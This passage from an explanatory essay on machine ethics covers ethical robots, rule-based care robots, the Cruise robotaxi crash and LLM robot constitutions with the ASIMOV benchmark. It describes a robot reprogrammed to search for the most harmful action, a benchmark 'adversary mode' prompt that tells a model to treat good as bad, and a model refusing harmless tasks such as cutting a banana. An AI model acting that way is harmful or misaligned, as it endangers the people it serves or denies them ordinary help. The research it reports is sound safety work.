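The Nao that stood in for the human was also unusually easy to predict. The robot's model assumed that the human walks in a straight line and stops when the robot comes within half a metre, and the stand-in was programmed to do both. A person might walk around the robot or start running. Frequent recalculation corrects small errors, but the stand-in covered only about 3 cm between recalculations, whereas a person walking at 1.4 metres per second would cover 1.4 metres.

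Vanderelst and Winfield recognise that the model of the human may be the hardest component to build, but they argue that it only has to be as complex as the robot's task. They cite a shopping robot that predicts when to approach a customer and a nursing robot that estimates a patient's comfort while lifting her. These examples support the extension claim for particular tasks. A medication robot would need to predict how a patient will react to a fourth reminder, which is much harder to infer from her position and posture.

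### One changed line of code

A robot that can predict what helps someone can also predict what harms them. In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) tested how hard it is to turn a robot that helps people into one that harms them.

One experiment used a simple game with two buttons on the floor, one right and one wrong. A Nao robot knew which was which, but a second Nao, playing the human, did not. The first robot could walk to either button, point at either one, or do nothing. In its model, the human would go wherever it pointed.

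The software scored each predicted outcome by the human's final distance *d*, in metres, from the wrong button:

q = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25)))

The score is about 0.08 if the human ends up on the wrong button and almost 1 if the human is a metre away from it. If the buttons are at least a metre apart, three of the robot's five actions score as follows:

| Robot's action | Human heading for the wrong button | Human heading for the right button |
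|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.08 | 1.00 |
| Point at the right button | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Point at the wrong button | 0.08 | 0.08 |

The ethical robot chose the action with the highest score for the human. It pointed to the right button when the human was heading for the wrong one, and otherwise didn't interfere. Vanderelst and Winfield then changed the line of code that determines whose score counts. When the robot used its own score instead of the human's, it went to the right button itself and ignored the human. When they put a minus sign in front of the human's score, it pointed to the wrong button if the human was heading for the right one, and did nothing if the human was already heading for the wrong one.

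The same is partly true of any program. Someone could change "stop" to "keep vacuuming" in the LADYBIRD tree, but the robot would then just act like an ordinary vacuum cleaner. The simulating robot is more dangerous when reversed because it searches its whole range of actions for the most harmful one, and a better model of the person helps it find a more harmful action. The Andersons' robot has the same weakness, since a programmer could make it choose the last action in its ranking instead of the first.

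The experiment shows that someone with access to the code can easily reverse the robot's conduct, but not how likely this is. Vanderelst and Winfield considered making each robot check its ethical rules against a secure server and shut down if they don't match. They doubted that this would stop a determined manufacturer or hacker, and concluded that preventing misuse requires laws. A central server can also fail, as DJI's did when it gave one customer access to thousands of other people's vacuum cleaners.

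The result changed Winfield's mind. In *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all*, he writes that two years earlier he believed the benefits outweighed the risks, but he now has serious doubts about putting ethical decision-making into safety-critical machines such as driverless cars. Winfield doesn't rank machines by risk, but the danger is probably greatest where manufacturers can update many robots remotely, because one altered line of code could affect them all. But a car without a model of pedestrians is also dangerous, so leaving out the ability to predict harm isn't necessarily safer.

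### What a proof can guarantee

Thirty-three runs can reveal a fault such as dithering, but they can't rule out others. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) uses model checking to get a stronger guarantee. A model checker works through every possible run of a program and tests whether a stated property always holds. If it doesn't, the checker can show a run that violates it.

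An exhaustive check requires a finite number of possible situations, so Dennis and colleagues replaced the arena with a 5 × 5 grid and put the hole in the middle. At each step the robot could move to any square, and each of two humans had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole.

The checker confirmed that the robot always reached its goal, but the humans sometimes fell into the hole. This happened when the hole lay between the robot and a human, so the robot couldn't reach the human in a straight line without falling in itself. A second tool calculated that the first human never fell in, while the second fell in with a probability of 71.875%. The difference was this large because the robot's first move in this setup always took it to the same far corner. Physical robots would give quite different figures.

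Dennis and colleagues proved a weaker property. If the robot believes that a human is in danger and that it has a safe path to that human, it never comes to believe that the human has fallen into the hole. "Believes" here means only that the statement is in the program's stored data.

They also tested the consequence engine without a grid, giving it four abstract actions that could each lead to any combination of four bad outcomes: the human in the hole, the robot in the hole, a collision for the human, and a collision for the robot. That makes 16 possible sets of outcomes for each action and 16⁴, or 65,536, for all four. In every case, the engine chose an action it predicted would put the human in the hole only if it predicted that all the others would too. It chose one that would put the robot in the hole only if each alternative would do the same or would harm the human. The decision logic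 therefore always follows the intended order of priorities, which no feasible number of trials with physical robots could establish.

However, both proofs cover only what the program has stored and predicted, which may not match the world. Suppose the tracking system places a human half a metre further from the hole than she is. The simulator predicts that she will be safe whatever the robot does, so the rule lets the robot continue to its goal. She falls in, but the theorem is still true because the program never predicted the fall. For the same reason, a vacuum cleaner that has been proved to stop whenever "animal" is true can still run over a beetle that the camera classifies as a crumb.

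The guarantee also doesn't cover the Python program that had controlled the e-pucks, because Dennis and colleagues wrote a new version of the engine in Java for the checker. Their engine considers only one action at a time, so it can't detect that a harmless move now will leave it with only bad options later. It also evaluates an outcome the same way in every context, which they think is too simple for many situations, especially in homes where privacy conflicts with the need to report something.

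The checker does not test whether the order of priorities is right. If a manufacturer put the robot's safety above the human's and stated that as the property to prove, the checker would confirm that too. An inspector who knows what the priorities should be could still rerun the check after each update and find a reversed line like the one Vanderelst and Winfield introduced, provided the manufacturer installs the same program that the inspector checked.

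### From better decisions to better records

Both groups have since worked on making a robot's choices easier to explain. *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent* (2018) restates the Andersons' method in terms of formal argumentation, a branch of logic that represents reasons for and against a conclusion. This suits their robot because its principle already compares actions duty by duty. The robot could tell a carer that it called her because the expected harm outweighed the patient's objection. If the harm score was wrong, the explanation would be wrong too, but it might still sound convincing. The Andersons list research on public opinion in policy decisions and on computational ethics as their more recent projects, the latest dating from 2022.

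In 2019 Bremner, Dennis and colleagues, in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, combined the simulator with decision logic that developers can verify. As in the earlier work, the system was a separate layer on top of the robot's normal controller, and they tested it on Nao robots, one of which stood in for a human. They also added an "ethical black box", which records the robot's reasoning as a flight recorder records an aircraft's data.

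Winfield describes a trial of this kind of recorder in a staged accident. Volunteers played the people involved, including a house manager, a cleaner, a neighbour and a paramedic. Two investigators compared the recorded data with the witnesses' accounts, which were not always reliable, and correctly worked out the robot's role. The recorder helps with a problem that neither proofs nor simulation can solve, because investigators can check the facts the robot stored against what really happened, though only after the accident and only if there is other evidence.

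Winfield discusses new standards for ethics and transparency in robotics on Robohub's *Robot Talk Episode 148* (2026). In *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't* (2025), he writes that no ethical robots are in real-world use yet and that there probably won't be any for some years.

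## The limits of explicit rules, and the fallback of stopping or asking

Even with perfect sensors, a rule-based care robot could do the wrong thing. Its software would correctly answer every question in its decision tree, but its designer chose the questions and the actions before the robot met the situation.

Most people would want a robot that looks after an elderly woman at home to follow the rule "do not enter an occupied bathroom". On an ordinary day the rule protects her privacy and costs nothing. Four events make it harder to apply:

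- She slips in the shower and can't get up.
- A pan catches fire in the kitchen, and she can't hear the smoke alarm over the running water.
- Her three-year-old grandson shuts himself in the bathroom and climbs into a full bath.
- A man phones the robot. He says that he is her son, that she isn't answering her phone, and that he needs the robot's help: it should go in and switch on its camera.

### Exceptions that nobody listed

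The obvious remedy is to add exceptions:

```
if the bathroom is occupied:
    stay out, unless
        the person inside has fallen, or
        the building is on fire, or
        the person inside is a small child alone, or
        someone asks for help
```

These exceptions need exceptions too. The woman may have fallen but now be sitting on the edge of the bath, telling the robot she is fine and to stay out. In a fire, a robot that drives into a small bathroom may block her only way out. The last line lets anyone who has the phone number get a camera into the bathroom.

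Four yes/no facts combine in only 16 ways, and a designer could check them all in an afternoon. But the rules don't account for circumstances nobody listed, such as water running out under the door. A designer could cover every case by adding "unless there is a good reason to go in", but no program can run that line until someone has worked out what counts as a good reason.

In *How Can We Trust a Robot?*, Kuipers (2018) writes that rules "always have exceptions and unintended consequences". He compares the boundary between right and wrong actions to a fractal, a shape whose outline shows more detail the closer one looks. A simple rule only approximates that boundary, so it gives some wrong answers near it. The metaphor fits the bathroom list, where each new exception corrects some cases and gets a few others wrong.

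Ramanayake and Nallur, in *Implementing Pro-social Rule Bending in an Elder-care Robot Environment*, simulated a similar case. Their robot follows a resident around her home to record her daily activities, and she tells it not to follow her into the bathroom. Her visits last 10 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 5. They compared a robot that always obeys its rules, one that adds up scores for the resident's autonomy, her well-being and the robot's battery level, and one that may break a rule when stored expert judgements of similar cases support it. The times below run from the start of the simulation, when she is still on her way to the bathroom:

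| Visit | Obeys its rules | Adds up scores | May break a rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes, nothing wrong | Stays out | Stays out | Stays out |
| 20 minutes, nothing wrong | Stays out | Stays out | Goes in after about 21 minutes |
| She never comes out | Stays out | Goes in after about 135 minutes | Goes in after about 21 minutes |

The rule-breaking robot can't see through walls, so until it enters, the healthy resident's visit looks the same to it as the visit of the one who never comes out. It therefore enters at the same point in both visits and intrudes on the healthy resident. Perfect sensing would prevent that mistake, but it would not help the obedient robot, which has no rule about falls or long visits and would stay outside even if it could see the resident on the floor.

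Ramanayake and Nallur deliberately left the rules incomplete to imitate real rule books. Their result therefore shows what a missing exception can do, but not how often a careful designer would miss one. One extra line with a time limit would have sent the obedient robot in too.

### When two rules apply at once

A care robot would also have rules such as "get help for anyone who is hurt" and "do what the resident tells you". If the resident hurts herself in a fall and orders the robot to stay out, it can't follow all of these rules.

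Ranking the rules would settle conflicts between them, but the right answer depends on how much is at stake on each side, which a fixed order ignores. If safety always comes before privacy, even a tiny risk overrides her wishes. Every shower carries some risk of a fall, so the robot would have to accompany her into every shower. With privacy always first, the robot would leave her on the floor after a fall. The Andersons' duty scores were an attempt to take the stakes into account.

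The number of possible conflicts also grows faster than the number of rules. Ten rules form 45 pairs, and 20 rules form 190. If the designer overlooks a pair, the program still acts, but the outcome may depend only on which question comes first in the decision tree.

Some conflicts between rules disappear when the robot has more actions to choose from. During the fire, the robot can obey both "warn the resident" and "stay out of the bathroom" if it can shout through the door. No extra action removes the conflict when a clear-headed adult is hurt and refuses help. A good human carer might also be unsure what to do, so the difficulty has little to do with programming.

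### Words without fixed edges

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart discussed a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule clearly covers cars, but it is less clear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or a toy car. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart called this the open texture of general words. They have a core of clear cases, surrounded by unclear cases that somebody has to decide. He thought lawmakers could not eliminate the unclear cases because they can't foresee every combination of facts and haven't settled what they want in cases they never imagined.

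The bathroom rule also has unclear boundaries. If the woman is brushing her teeth with the door open, it is doubtful whether the bathroom counts as "occupied". If the robot pushes the door a few centimetres and calls her name, it may or may not have entered. "Harm" is even harder to define. A broken hip is harm, but people will disagree about whether ten minutes on a cold floor counts, or the humiliation of lying naked in front of a camera. Even a perfect sensor would not settle these questions.

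If a designer defines "occupied" to mean that any part of a person is beyond the door frame, the program always gets an answer. But the robot will refuse to bring the woman her glasses while she brushes her teeth with the door open, even though the reason for the rule doesn't apply. Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, points out that human laws face the same difficulty and that many lawmakers leave them vague on purpose. The laws still work because judges and lawyers interpret them in new cases. A robot outside a bathroom at three in the morning has nobody to interpret its rules unless its designers provide someone.

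How vague a word is in practice depends on the machine. For a self-driving car, Stenseke writes, "do not harm others" comes close to "do not collide with them", whereas a social robot in a classroom could cause harm in countless ways. The vacuum cleaner is simpler still, since almost the only way it can harm a ladybird is to suck it in. Designers of care robots can't narrow "harm" this way, because much of the harm they can do is to people's feelings and independence. Theterm "non-combatant" poses a similar problem for military robots, and Kuipers describes the category as difficult both to specify and to learn.

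### Knowing which facts to check

Suppose the robot correctly decides to enter the room where the woman has fallen. She is lying against the door, which opens inwards, and the robot pushes it into her head. Its sensors could have located her exactly, but its decision tree contained no question about where she was lying.

This is a version of the frame problem. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described the original, technical version in 1969. A program that reasons in logic needs statements about what each action changes and what it leaves alone. Moving a cup, for instance, doesn't change the colour of the walls. With 50 actions and 1,000 facts, a programmer might need up to 50,000 statements about what stays the same. Logicians have since found compact ways to express these in many formal settings.

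Philosophers use the name "frame problem" for the broader problem of picking out the facts that matter without first examining every fact. Daniel Dennett illustrated it in 1984 with a robot that has to rescue its battery from a room with a time bomb. The robot pulls out the wagon holding the battery, but the bomb is on the same wagon. The engineers then build a second robot that works out the side effects of its actions, but it is still working through irrelevant ones when the bomb goes off.

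A decision tree avoids endless checking because the designer has picked the relevant facts in advance. This makes it fast, but it also means the robot ignores everything else. That works well for a vacuum cleaner, since few facts bear on whether it should stop, but much less well in traffic. Kuipers gives the example of a ball that bounces into the street from between parked cars. The ball can't damage a passing car, but a good driver slows down because a child may be running after it. A car that follows Bendel's braking tree would ignore the ball as a small lifeless object. A designer who knows the example can add a question about balls, but has to anticipate other cases, such as a shopping trolley or a dog lead, separately.

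### Does a fact always count the same way?

Despite the difficulties described so far, a longer and better list of rules might still be correct. Some philosophers, called particularists, doubt that morality consists of such rules at all. The best known is Jonathan Dancy, who defended the view in *Ethics Without Principles* (2004).

Dancy starts from the claim that a feature can be a reason for an action in one case and no reason, or even a reason against it, in another. If you borrowed a book from someone, that is normally a reason to return it to them, but it no longer is if you learn that they stole it from the library. An adult's shout of "don't come in!" from the bathroom is a reason to stay out, but the same shout from a three-year-old gives a parent a reason to look in at once.

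Dancy takes a moral principle to state that a feature always counts in favour of an action or always counts against it. If the same feature can count for one action and against another, depending on what else is true, such principles are false. Good moral judgement then consists in seeing how the features of a particular case fit together, and a list of rules can't replace it.

Generalists, who think that morality rests on principles, have two replies. The first is to build the condition into the principle, so that it covers only requests from competent adults. Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge argued in *Principled Ethics* (2006) that reversals don't refute principles, because a principle can state when a feature counts. The second is that only superficial features reverse. On this view, the words "don't come in" matter because of privacy and safety, which always count the same way, and the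 child's shout is evidence of danger.

Particularists answer that the list of conditions will never end. For example, a competent adult's request may still count for little if someone is forcing her to make it. The two sides therefore disagree about whether anyone could complete the list, or state the deeper features so that they always count the same way.

McKeever and Ridge are right that reversals alone don't rule out principles. But their reply is of limited use to a programmer, who needs the conditions stated in terms a machine can check, and "competent adult" and "privacy" are not such terms. Particularism doesn't undermine the ladybird robot, because reasons reverse when circumstances change, and the relevant circumstances rarely change on a living-room floor. Both sides could accept "stop for ladybirds" as a good rule of thumb for a vacuum cleaner, and both should expect a rule taken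 from one setting to give wrong results in another. This counts against the extension claim whichever side is right.

In 2000, Brad Hooker raised another objection to particularism, one that applies well to machines. People need to predict what others will do, and it is hard to trust someone who promises only to judge each case as it comes. A resident will probably want to know in advance when the robot may bring a camera into her bathroom. She may reasonably prefer a published rule that is wrong in rare cases to better judgement that she can't predict.

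### What results on computational complexity show

Another argument against moral machines comes from complexity theory, the mathematical study of how the work needed to solve a problem grows with its size. Stenseke introduces it with the example of a salad bar. Some ingredients taste good separately and terrible together, so the only sure way to find the best salad is to consider every combination. With *n* ingredients, there are 2ⁿ − 1 combinations. For 30 ingredients, that makes 1,073,741,823 salads, and imagining one per second would take 34 years.

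Computer scientists call a problem tractable if the number of steps needed to solve it grows no faster than some fixed power of its size, such as *n*² or *n*³. As far as anyone knows, the salad problem is not tractable, and many moral problems resemble it. In the worst case, finding the best set from *n* possible actions means comparing 2ⁿ sets, and finding the best order for them means comparing *n*! orders. Planning under uncertainty is harder still. If the machine can observe only part of its surroundings and its plan has no fixed end, no algorithm can solve every case, however long it runs.

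Stenseke concludes from results like these that perfect moral machines "are impossible". Miles Brundage had argued less formally, in *Limitations and Risks of Machine Ethics* (2014), that machine ethics may make good behaviour more likely but can't guarantee it, because of the nature of ethics, the limits of computers and the complexity of the world.

These results rule out a machine that finds the best action in every possible situation, but they matter much less for a robot deciding whether to enter a bathroom. Ramanayake and Nallur's robot can stay out, go in, or go and charge its battery. It has to compare only three options to choose its next action, and 3¹⁰, or 59,049, sequences to plan ten decisions ahead, which is still easy for a computer. But it makes a decision every 30 seconds of simulated time, so a 20-minute plan contains 40 decisions and about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ possible sequences.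 Checking them all at a billion per second would take about 385 years. Even with only three actions, the robot therefore has to plan only a short way ahead or use a method that doesn't check every sequence.

Rules are such a shortcut. Stenseke cites work by Lindner and colleagues on checking whether a plan is permissible. Checking whether each action obeys a duty took computation proportional only to the length of the plan, but a utilitarian test of the consequences was intractable as far as anyone knows. A robot that looks up a stored response takes the same short time in every situation.

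That speed depends on two conditions, which Stenseke calls immensely hard to satisfy. The machine must recognise the situation correctly, and the stored response must be right every time that situation occurs. Perfect sensing would help with the first condition, but the second fails whenever there is an exception the rules don't list. The people who collect the rules now have to do the hard work instead of the robot's processor, and a faster computer can't do it for them.

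Complexity results also describe the worst case, and the cases a robot meets may be much easier. Stenseke accepts that the results may have limited relevance for many real systems, and that an analysis of a self-driving car is of little use unless it starts from what that particular car can do. People can be decent carers without computing the best possible action. A household robot doesn't need to be perfect either, and proving that it can't be doesn't show that it will behave badly.

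### Restrict the task, and otherwise stop, warn or ask

Designers of simple moral machines don't claim that their rules cover everything. They deal with these limits by giving the machine a narrow task and having it stop, warn someone or ask a person when its rules or information don't settle what to do. Bendel writes that moral machines usually move in "open worlds", which designers have to partly close.

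The reply works better than the philosophical objections suggest. A robot outside the bathroom could knock and ask, "Are you all right?" If the woman says yes, it stays out. If she doesn't answer, it asks again more loudly, then calls a carer, and goes in only if nobody can come. This procedure needs no theory of privacy. It helps with the fall and the fire, and it deals with the caller because the robot can ask her through the door whether she wants to talk to her son. Much of the dilemma in Ramanayake and Nallur's simulation arises because the robot can't knock or call anyone.

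The procedure is much worse for the child. A three-year-old can drown in minutes, and the robot would spend some of them waiting for an answer. Each fallback depends on conditions that the designer has to check:

| Fallback | When it works | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | Nobody comes to harm while the machine stands still | The machine blocks an exit, or someone needs it to act |
| Warn | Someone can hear the warning and act on it | The person is unconscious, or is a small child |
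| Ask a person | Someone who can judge the situation answers in time | Nobody answers, or the answer comes too late |

Allen and colleagues describe a case in which asking a person worked. Colin Allen drove from Texas to California and first tried to buy petrol with one of his credit cards near the Pacific coast. The company's computer flagged the purchase as suspicious because there was no trail of payments across the country. He phoned the company, and an employee listened to his explanation and removed the flag. This delayed Allen by a few minutes, but the employee could learn something that the computer had no way of finding out.

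Neither condition holds when a car hands control to a person in an emergency. Bendel writes that autonomous cars must either respond adequately or escalate to humans. At 50 km/h a car covers about 14 metres per second, so it travels almost 70 metres if a passenger needs five seconds to look up and understand what is happening. Escalation is suitable for a closed road ahead, but too slow when a pedestrian steps out from behind a van.

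A robot that asks for help also needs someone available to answer. Suppose a care company watches over 100 homes, each robot asks for help five times a day, and each request takes two minutes. That makes almost 17 hours of work a day, and two residents may still need help at the same moment. If nearly all the requests are trivial, the staff will probably begin to approve them without looking closely.

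The robot also has to ask the right person. In *When Exceptions Are the Norm*, Sarathy, Arnold and Scheutz propose consent as a research topic of its own, because robots' existing models rely on fairly direct social cues and mostly cover one person dealing with one robot. The phone call to the care robot involves three parties, and the son agrees to the camera even though it would show his mother.

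Stopping also has drawbacks, which is why Bendel exempted insects from his car's braking rule. A car travelling at 50 km/h needs about 19 metres to stop on a dry road. If there were always an insect within that distance, a car that braked for insects could never drive at 50 km/h, which would make it useless.

Each time a designer removes a rule that makes the machine stop, the machine becomes more useful but does more of the harm that the rule prevented. Most people will accept this trade-off when the harm is to insects. The designer of a care robot that stops or asks too often faces the same choice, but there the resident bears any harm that results from the robot asking less often.

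A designer can restrict what a machine does, but not what happens around it. Selling the care robot only as a device for recording daily activities does not prevent the grandson from climbing into the bath. For a vacuum cleaner, stopping is nearly always harmless, so it works as a fallback where the rules have gaps. Around people, doing nothing is sometimes the worst choice, and the designer then needs rules for the fallback too.

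### A robotaxi that pulled over

On 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, seriously injured a woman in San Francisco while carrying out a fallback. Cruise commissioned the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate its dealings with regulators and the engineering consultancy Exponent to investigate the technical causes. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the two reports into a single timeline.

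The woman was crossing against a pedestrian signal and had stopped in the next lane, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. A Nissan with a human driver hit her and threw her in front of the robotaxi. The times count from the moment when the robotaxi hit her:

| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| −4.8 | The software's predicted paths for the Nissan and the woman are consistent with a collision |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her |
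| −0.8 | She enters the robotaxi's lane, about 6.6 metres ahead of it |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at 30 km/h, and its software registers a side impact |
| 1.78 | The car comes to a stop with her underneath |
| 1.83 | The car starts to pull over |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect to the car while it is still moving |
| 8.8 | The car stops for good, after dragging her about 6 metres |

Almost five seconds before the impact, the software had predicted paths for both the Nissan and the woman, but it didn't account for a possible collision between them. This failure to combine facts it already had is a real-world example of the frame problem. According to Exponent, the robotaxi could have avoided her completely if it had braked as soon as she entered its lane.

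The car's worst decision, made after it had stopped, was to pull over to reach a "minimal risk condition", the engineering term for a safe stopped state. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* lists the three errors that Exponent found behind this movement. The software failed to detect where the woman was, misidentified which part of the car had hit her, and was wrong about the car's position. Without these errors, the car would have made an emergency stop.

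The decision logic had therefore acted on false facts. That does little to excuse the fallback's failure, because designers include a fallback for situations that the machine may have misunderstood. Cruise's fallback relied on the same mistaken picture of the surroundings. The car stopped early because of a different kind of measurement. It detected wheel slip caused by the woman's trapped body and slowed to a halt. Otherwise it might have dragged her for up to 30 metres.

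Koopman argues that after a collision the car should have waited briefly for its remote staff. The timeline supports him. The staff connected within five seconds of the impact, but the car had moved off again a twentieth of a second after stopping. They could see and hear enough to recognise that the car had hit a pedestrian. Exponent conceded that an attentive human driver would not have driven on without checking.

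Stranded robotaxis had blocked traffic and obstructed emergency crews in San Francisco, and Cruise had faced heavy criticism for it. Koopman suggests that this pressure may be part of why Cruise designed the car to clear the lane, though the reports don't establish this. If he is right, Cruise was trying to make stopping less disruptive, much as Bendel did when he exempted insects. But a blocked street is a minor problem compared with moving a car while someone may be underneath it.

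The people responsible for the fallback also made mistakes. A bystander alerted emergency services two minutes after the crash, and the investigation reports contain no sign that Cruise or its contractors called them. Twenty minutes after the crash, Cruise still classified it as a minor collision. A remote operator can make a machine safer only if the company has decided what the operator should do.

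The two investigations are not fully independent evidence. Smith (2024) notes that Quinn Emanuel's clients include both Cruise and General Motors, and Koopman advises readers to assume that both reports show Cruise in the best possible light. This makes their unfavorable findings about the car more credible, because Cruise had no reason to exaggerate them.

The woman survived. Fortune (2024) reports that Cruise at first told some regulators that the car had stopped after hitting her, but not that it had dragged her. On 24 October 2023 California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's driverless permits, and Cruise says the department cited this omission as one reason. In November Cruise recalled 950 vehicles. Its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned, and the company dismissed nine executives and laid off 24% of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after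 scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). The US Department of Justice and the Securities and Exchange Commission were among the agencies that opened investigations. In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business.

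## Replacing parts of the system with learned models

The students who built the HAPPY HEDGEHOG mower trained an image-recognition model on hundreds of photos to detect one species. A developer in 2026 can send the camera image to a vision-language model, a learned model that answers questions about pictures, and ask whether an animal is in front of the mower. The developer can use the same question for leverets and toads without collecting photos of either.

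This advance makes it much easier to turn measurements into facts, which was the weakest step in Bendel's machines. It doesn't improve the measurements themselves, and ladybirds are so small and rare that misses and false alarms remain a problem.

Language models can now take over some of the decision logic too. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) quotes roboticists explaining in 2009 why they couldn't build Asimov's laws into a robot: "they are in English – how the heck do you program that?" A language model accepts rules in English, and Google's earlier AutoRT system used such rules to stop one from choosing tasks that involved people, animals, sharp objects or electrical appliances, according to Slashdot's *Google's DeepMind Unveils Safer Robot Advances With 'Robot Constitution'*.

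### A cat in the washing machine

Developers can combine written rules with learned models in at least three ways. Suppose a household robot has to load the washing machine, fetch the detergent and start the wash. While it fetches the detergent, the cat climbs into the drum. The owner has given the robot the rule "never start the machine with an animal inside".

In the design closest to a decision tree, a vision-language model supplies the facts and hand-written rules decide what the robot does. Just before the robot presses the button, the program sends the model a picture of the drum and asks, "Is there an animal inside?" If the answer is yes, the robot leaves the machine off and calls the owner. The most likely error is that the model misses a grey cat on a grey towel. If the program logs the picture, the question and the answer, an investigator could easily trace this error, but couldn't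 tell from the log why the model made it. The rules can still fail too, for example if the designer never wrote a question about a phone left in a trouser pocket. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes a similar design, in which Google DeepMind's model halts a humanoid robot when a person is nearby and resumes work once the area is clear.

A language model can instead apply the rules itself. The developer gives it the owner's rules and the picture, and asks whether the robot may start the machine. This covers more situations, because a model that has learned what water does to phones may also reject a load with a phone in it. But errors are harder to trace. If the model approves the wash, it may have overlooked the cat, recognised the cat without inferring that the wash would kill it, or given the order to do the laundry more weight than the rule. The developer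 can't tell which of these happened from a log of approvals and refusals. The developer can ask the model for a reason, but the reason it gives may not describe what led to the approval.

A language model can also translate the rule into a formula, which a conventional program then checks against the robot's plan. The usual notation is linear temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always" and "until" to ordinary logic. A correct translation would be:

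always (the machine starts → no animal is in the drum)

The model might instead produce "the machine does not start until the robot has checked the drum". A robot that checks the drum, fetches the detergent and then starts the machine satisfies this similar-sounding formula even if the cat is inside. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) makes the general point that a formally valid plan can still miss what the user meant by safety. This error is the easiest to trace, because anyone who can read temporal logic can find the fault in the stored formula. Even with the correct formula, the program still has to get the fact "an animal is in the drum" from a sensor or a vision-language model.

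*When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) reviews several research systems that use such formulas. RoboGuard translates the safety rules and then builds a controller that reconciles them with the robot's plan, even if someone has tampered with the plan. The Safety Chip checks each action as the robot's software proposes it. SELP has the model produce several translations and takes a vote among them, which should remove occasional mistakes but not a mistake that the model makes nearly every time. Another system turns unsafe behaviour into new rules after each run and removes rules that trigger too often. Removing them keeps the robot from getting stuck, but the system may also remove a rule that triggers often because the danger is common.

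### How Google DeepMind generated robot constitutions

A robot constitution is a list of rules for safe behaviour, written in ordinary language, that developers place in front of each request to a model. Sermanet and colleagues at Google DeepMind had models write the rules:

1. They took random frames from videos of robots and people doing everyday tasks in homes and offices.
2. A vision-language model suggested a dangerous addition to each picture, such as a small child next to the robot, and an image generator added it.
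3. The vision-language model invented several contexts for the new picture, with good, neutral and bad instructions for each. It also wrote rules that would exclude the bad ones. A picture with an added chainsaw produced the rule "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being".
4. A procedure called auto-merge went through the long list of rules and kept a rule only if the constitution didn't already cover it and it caused no ethical conflict.
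5. In auto-amending, a language model invented a situation in which a rule gave the wrong result, then changed the rule to handle it. The team repeated this up to ten times.

Auto-amending automates the search for exceptions to a rule, which a designer would otherwise do by hand, as with the bathroom rule. The resulting rules tend to be wordy and general. Asimov's first law, for instance, could prevent a robot surgeon from operating because surgery injures the patient, so the amended version requires the robot to minimise harm. This corrects the mistake, but the robot now has to judge which action does the least harm.

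Sermanet and colleagues argue that a constitution suits robots because people can read and edit it. Their best-scoring constitution contains 128 rules and about 298,000 characters, or roughly 150 book pages. Few owners will check a text that long for mistakes.

### What the ASIMOV scores measure

The team also built the ASIMOV benchmark, in which a model reads or sees a scene and judges whether an instruction is undesirable or, if the model has a constitution, whether the instruction violates it. The scenes come from the edited pictures, injury reports by about 100 American hospitals, and ethical dilemmas, many taken from science fiction. The score is the share of answers that match human raters' judgements. The collection contains almost three million instructions, but most are for training, and people labelled only 1,140.

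The highest score Sermanet and colleagues report is 84.3%, which is the average of two modes. In normal mode, the model simply answers the questions. In adversary mode, the prompt tells it to treat good as bad but still to obey its constitution. These are four of the results for Gemini 1.5 Pro:

| Constitution | Characters | Normal | Adversary | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
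| Asimov's three laws | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| Two lines about a "good person", amended once | 929 | 88.8% | 61.3% | 75.1% |
| 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

The long constitution clearly helps when someone has corrupted the model. A model needs a sense of good and bad to "act as a good person would", but not to follow a specific rule such as "Do not exit the fenced area". In normal mode, the 128 rules improve the model's score by only about 4 percentage points over having no constitution, and a two-line constitution does slightly better. Even the 4 points may overstate the benefit, because the model without a constitution had to answer a vaguer question, and because the team compared 339 constitutions, so the best score probably owed a little to luck.

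The team also tried a constitution in live video calls. The model correctly objected to using a knife on a hand, citing rule 29, "I should avoid harming living things". But it also objected to cutting a banana, citing rule 35, because it counted the banana as fragile. It also applied rule 29 to an egg. Sermanet and colleagues regard this as a moral judgement on which people disagree, not a failure. A person correcting the constitution can at least start with the rules the model cited.

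*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) presents the second edition of a benchmark, with 319 text scenes, 287 videos and 164 pictures paired with a robot's physical limits. The three leading models of September 2025 identified the most likely injury from a text description 92.3% of the time on average. They did worse on video, by 27% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40% for GPT-5. When the models had to point to objects that a robot could safely handle, given limits such as "I cannot lift objects over 20kg", they broke the limits in 38.6% to 75% of cases. Newer models probably do better, but the gap between text and video matters for any household robot, because it has to recognize danger from camera images without a written description.

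High agreement with raters is good evidence that a model has learned common views about danger. It is weaker evidence about contested cases, because Jindal and colleagues removed scenes on which their five raters disagreed too much. It is even weaker evidence of how a model would act, because the model judges an action that someone else has already described and doesn't have to notice the danger while doing something else. Cui, Zhao and colleagues (2026) likewise argue in *EmbodiSafety* that yes/no judgements and tests of rule following don't adequately show whether a model understands hazards.

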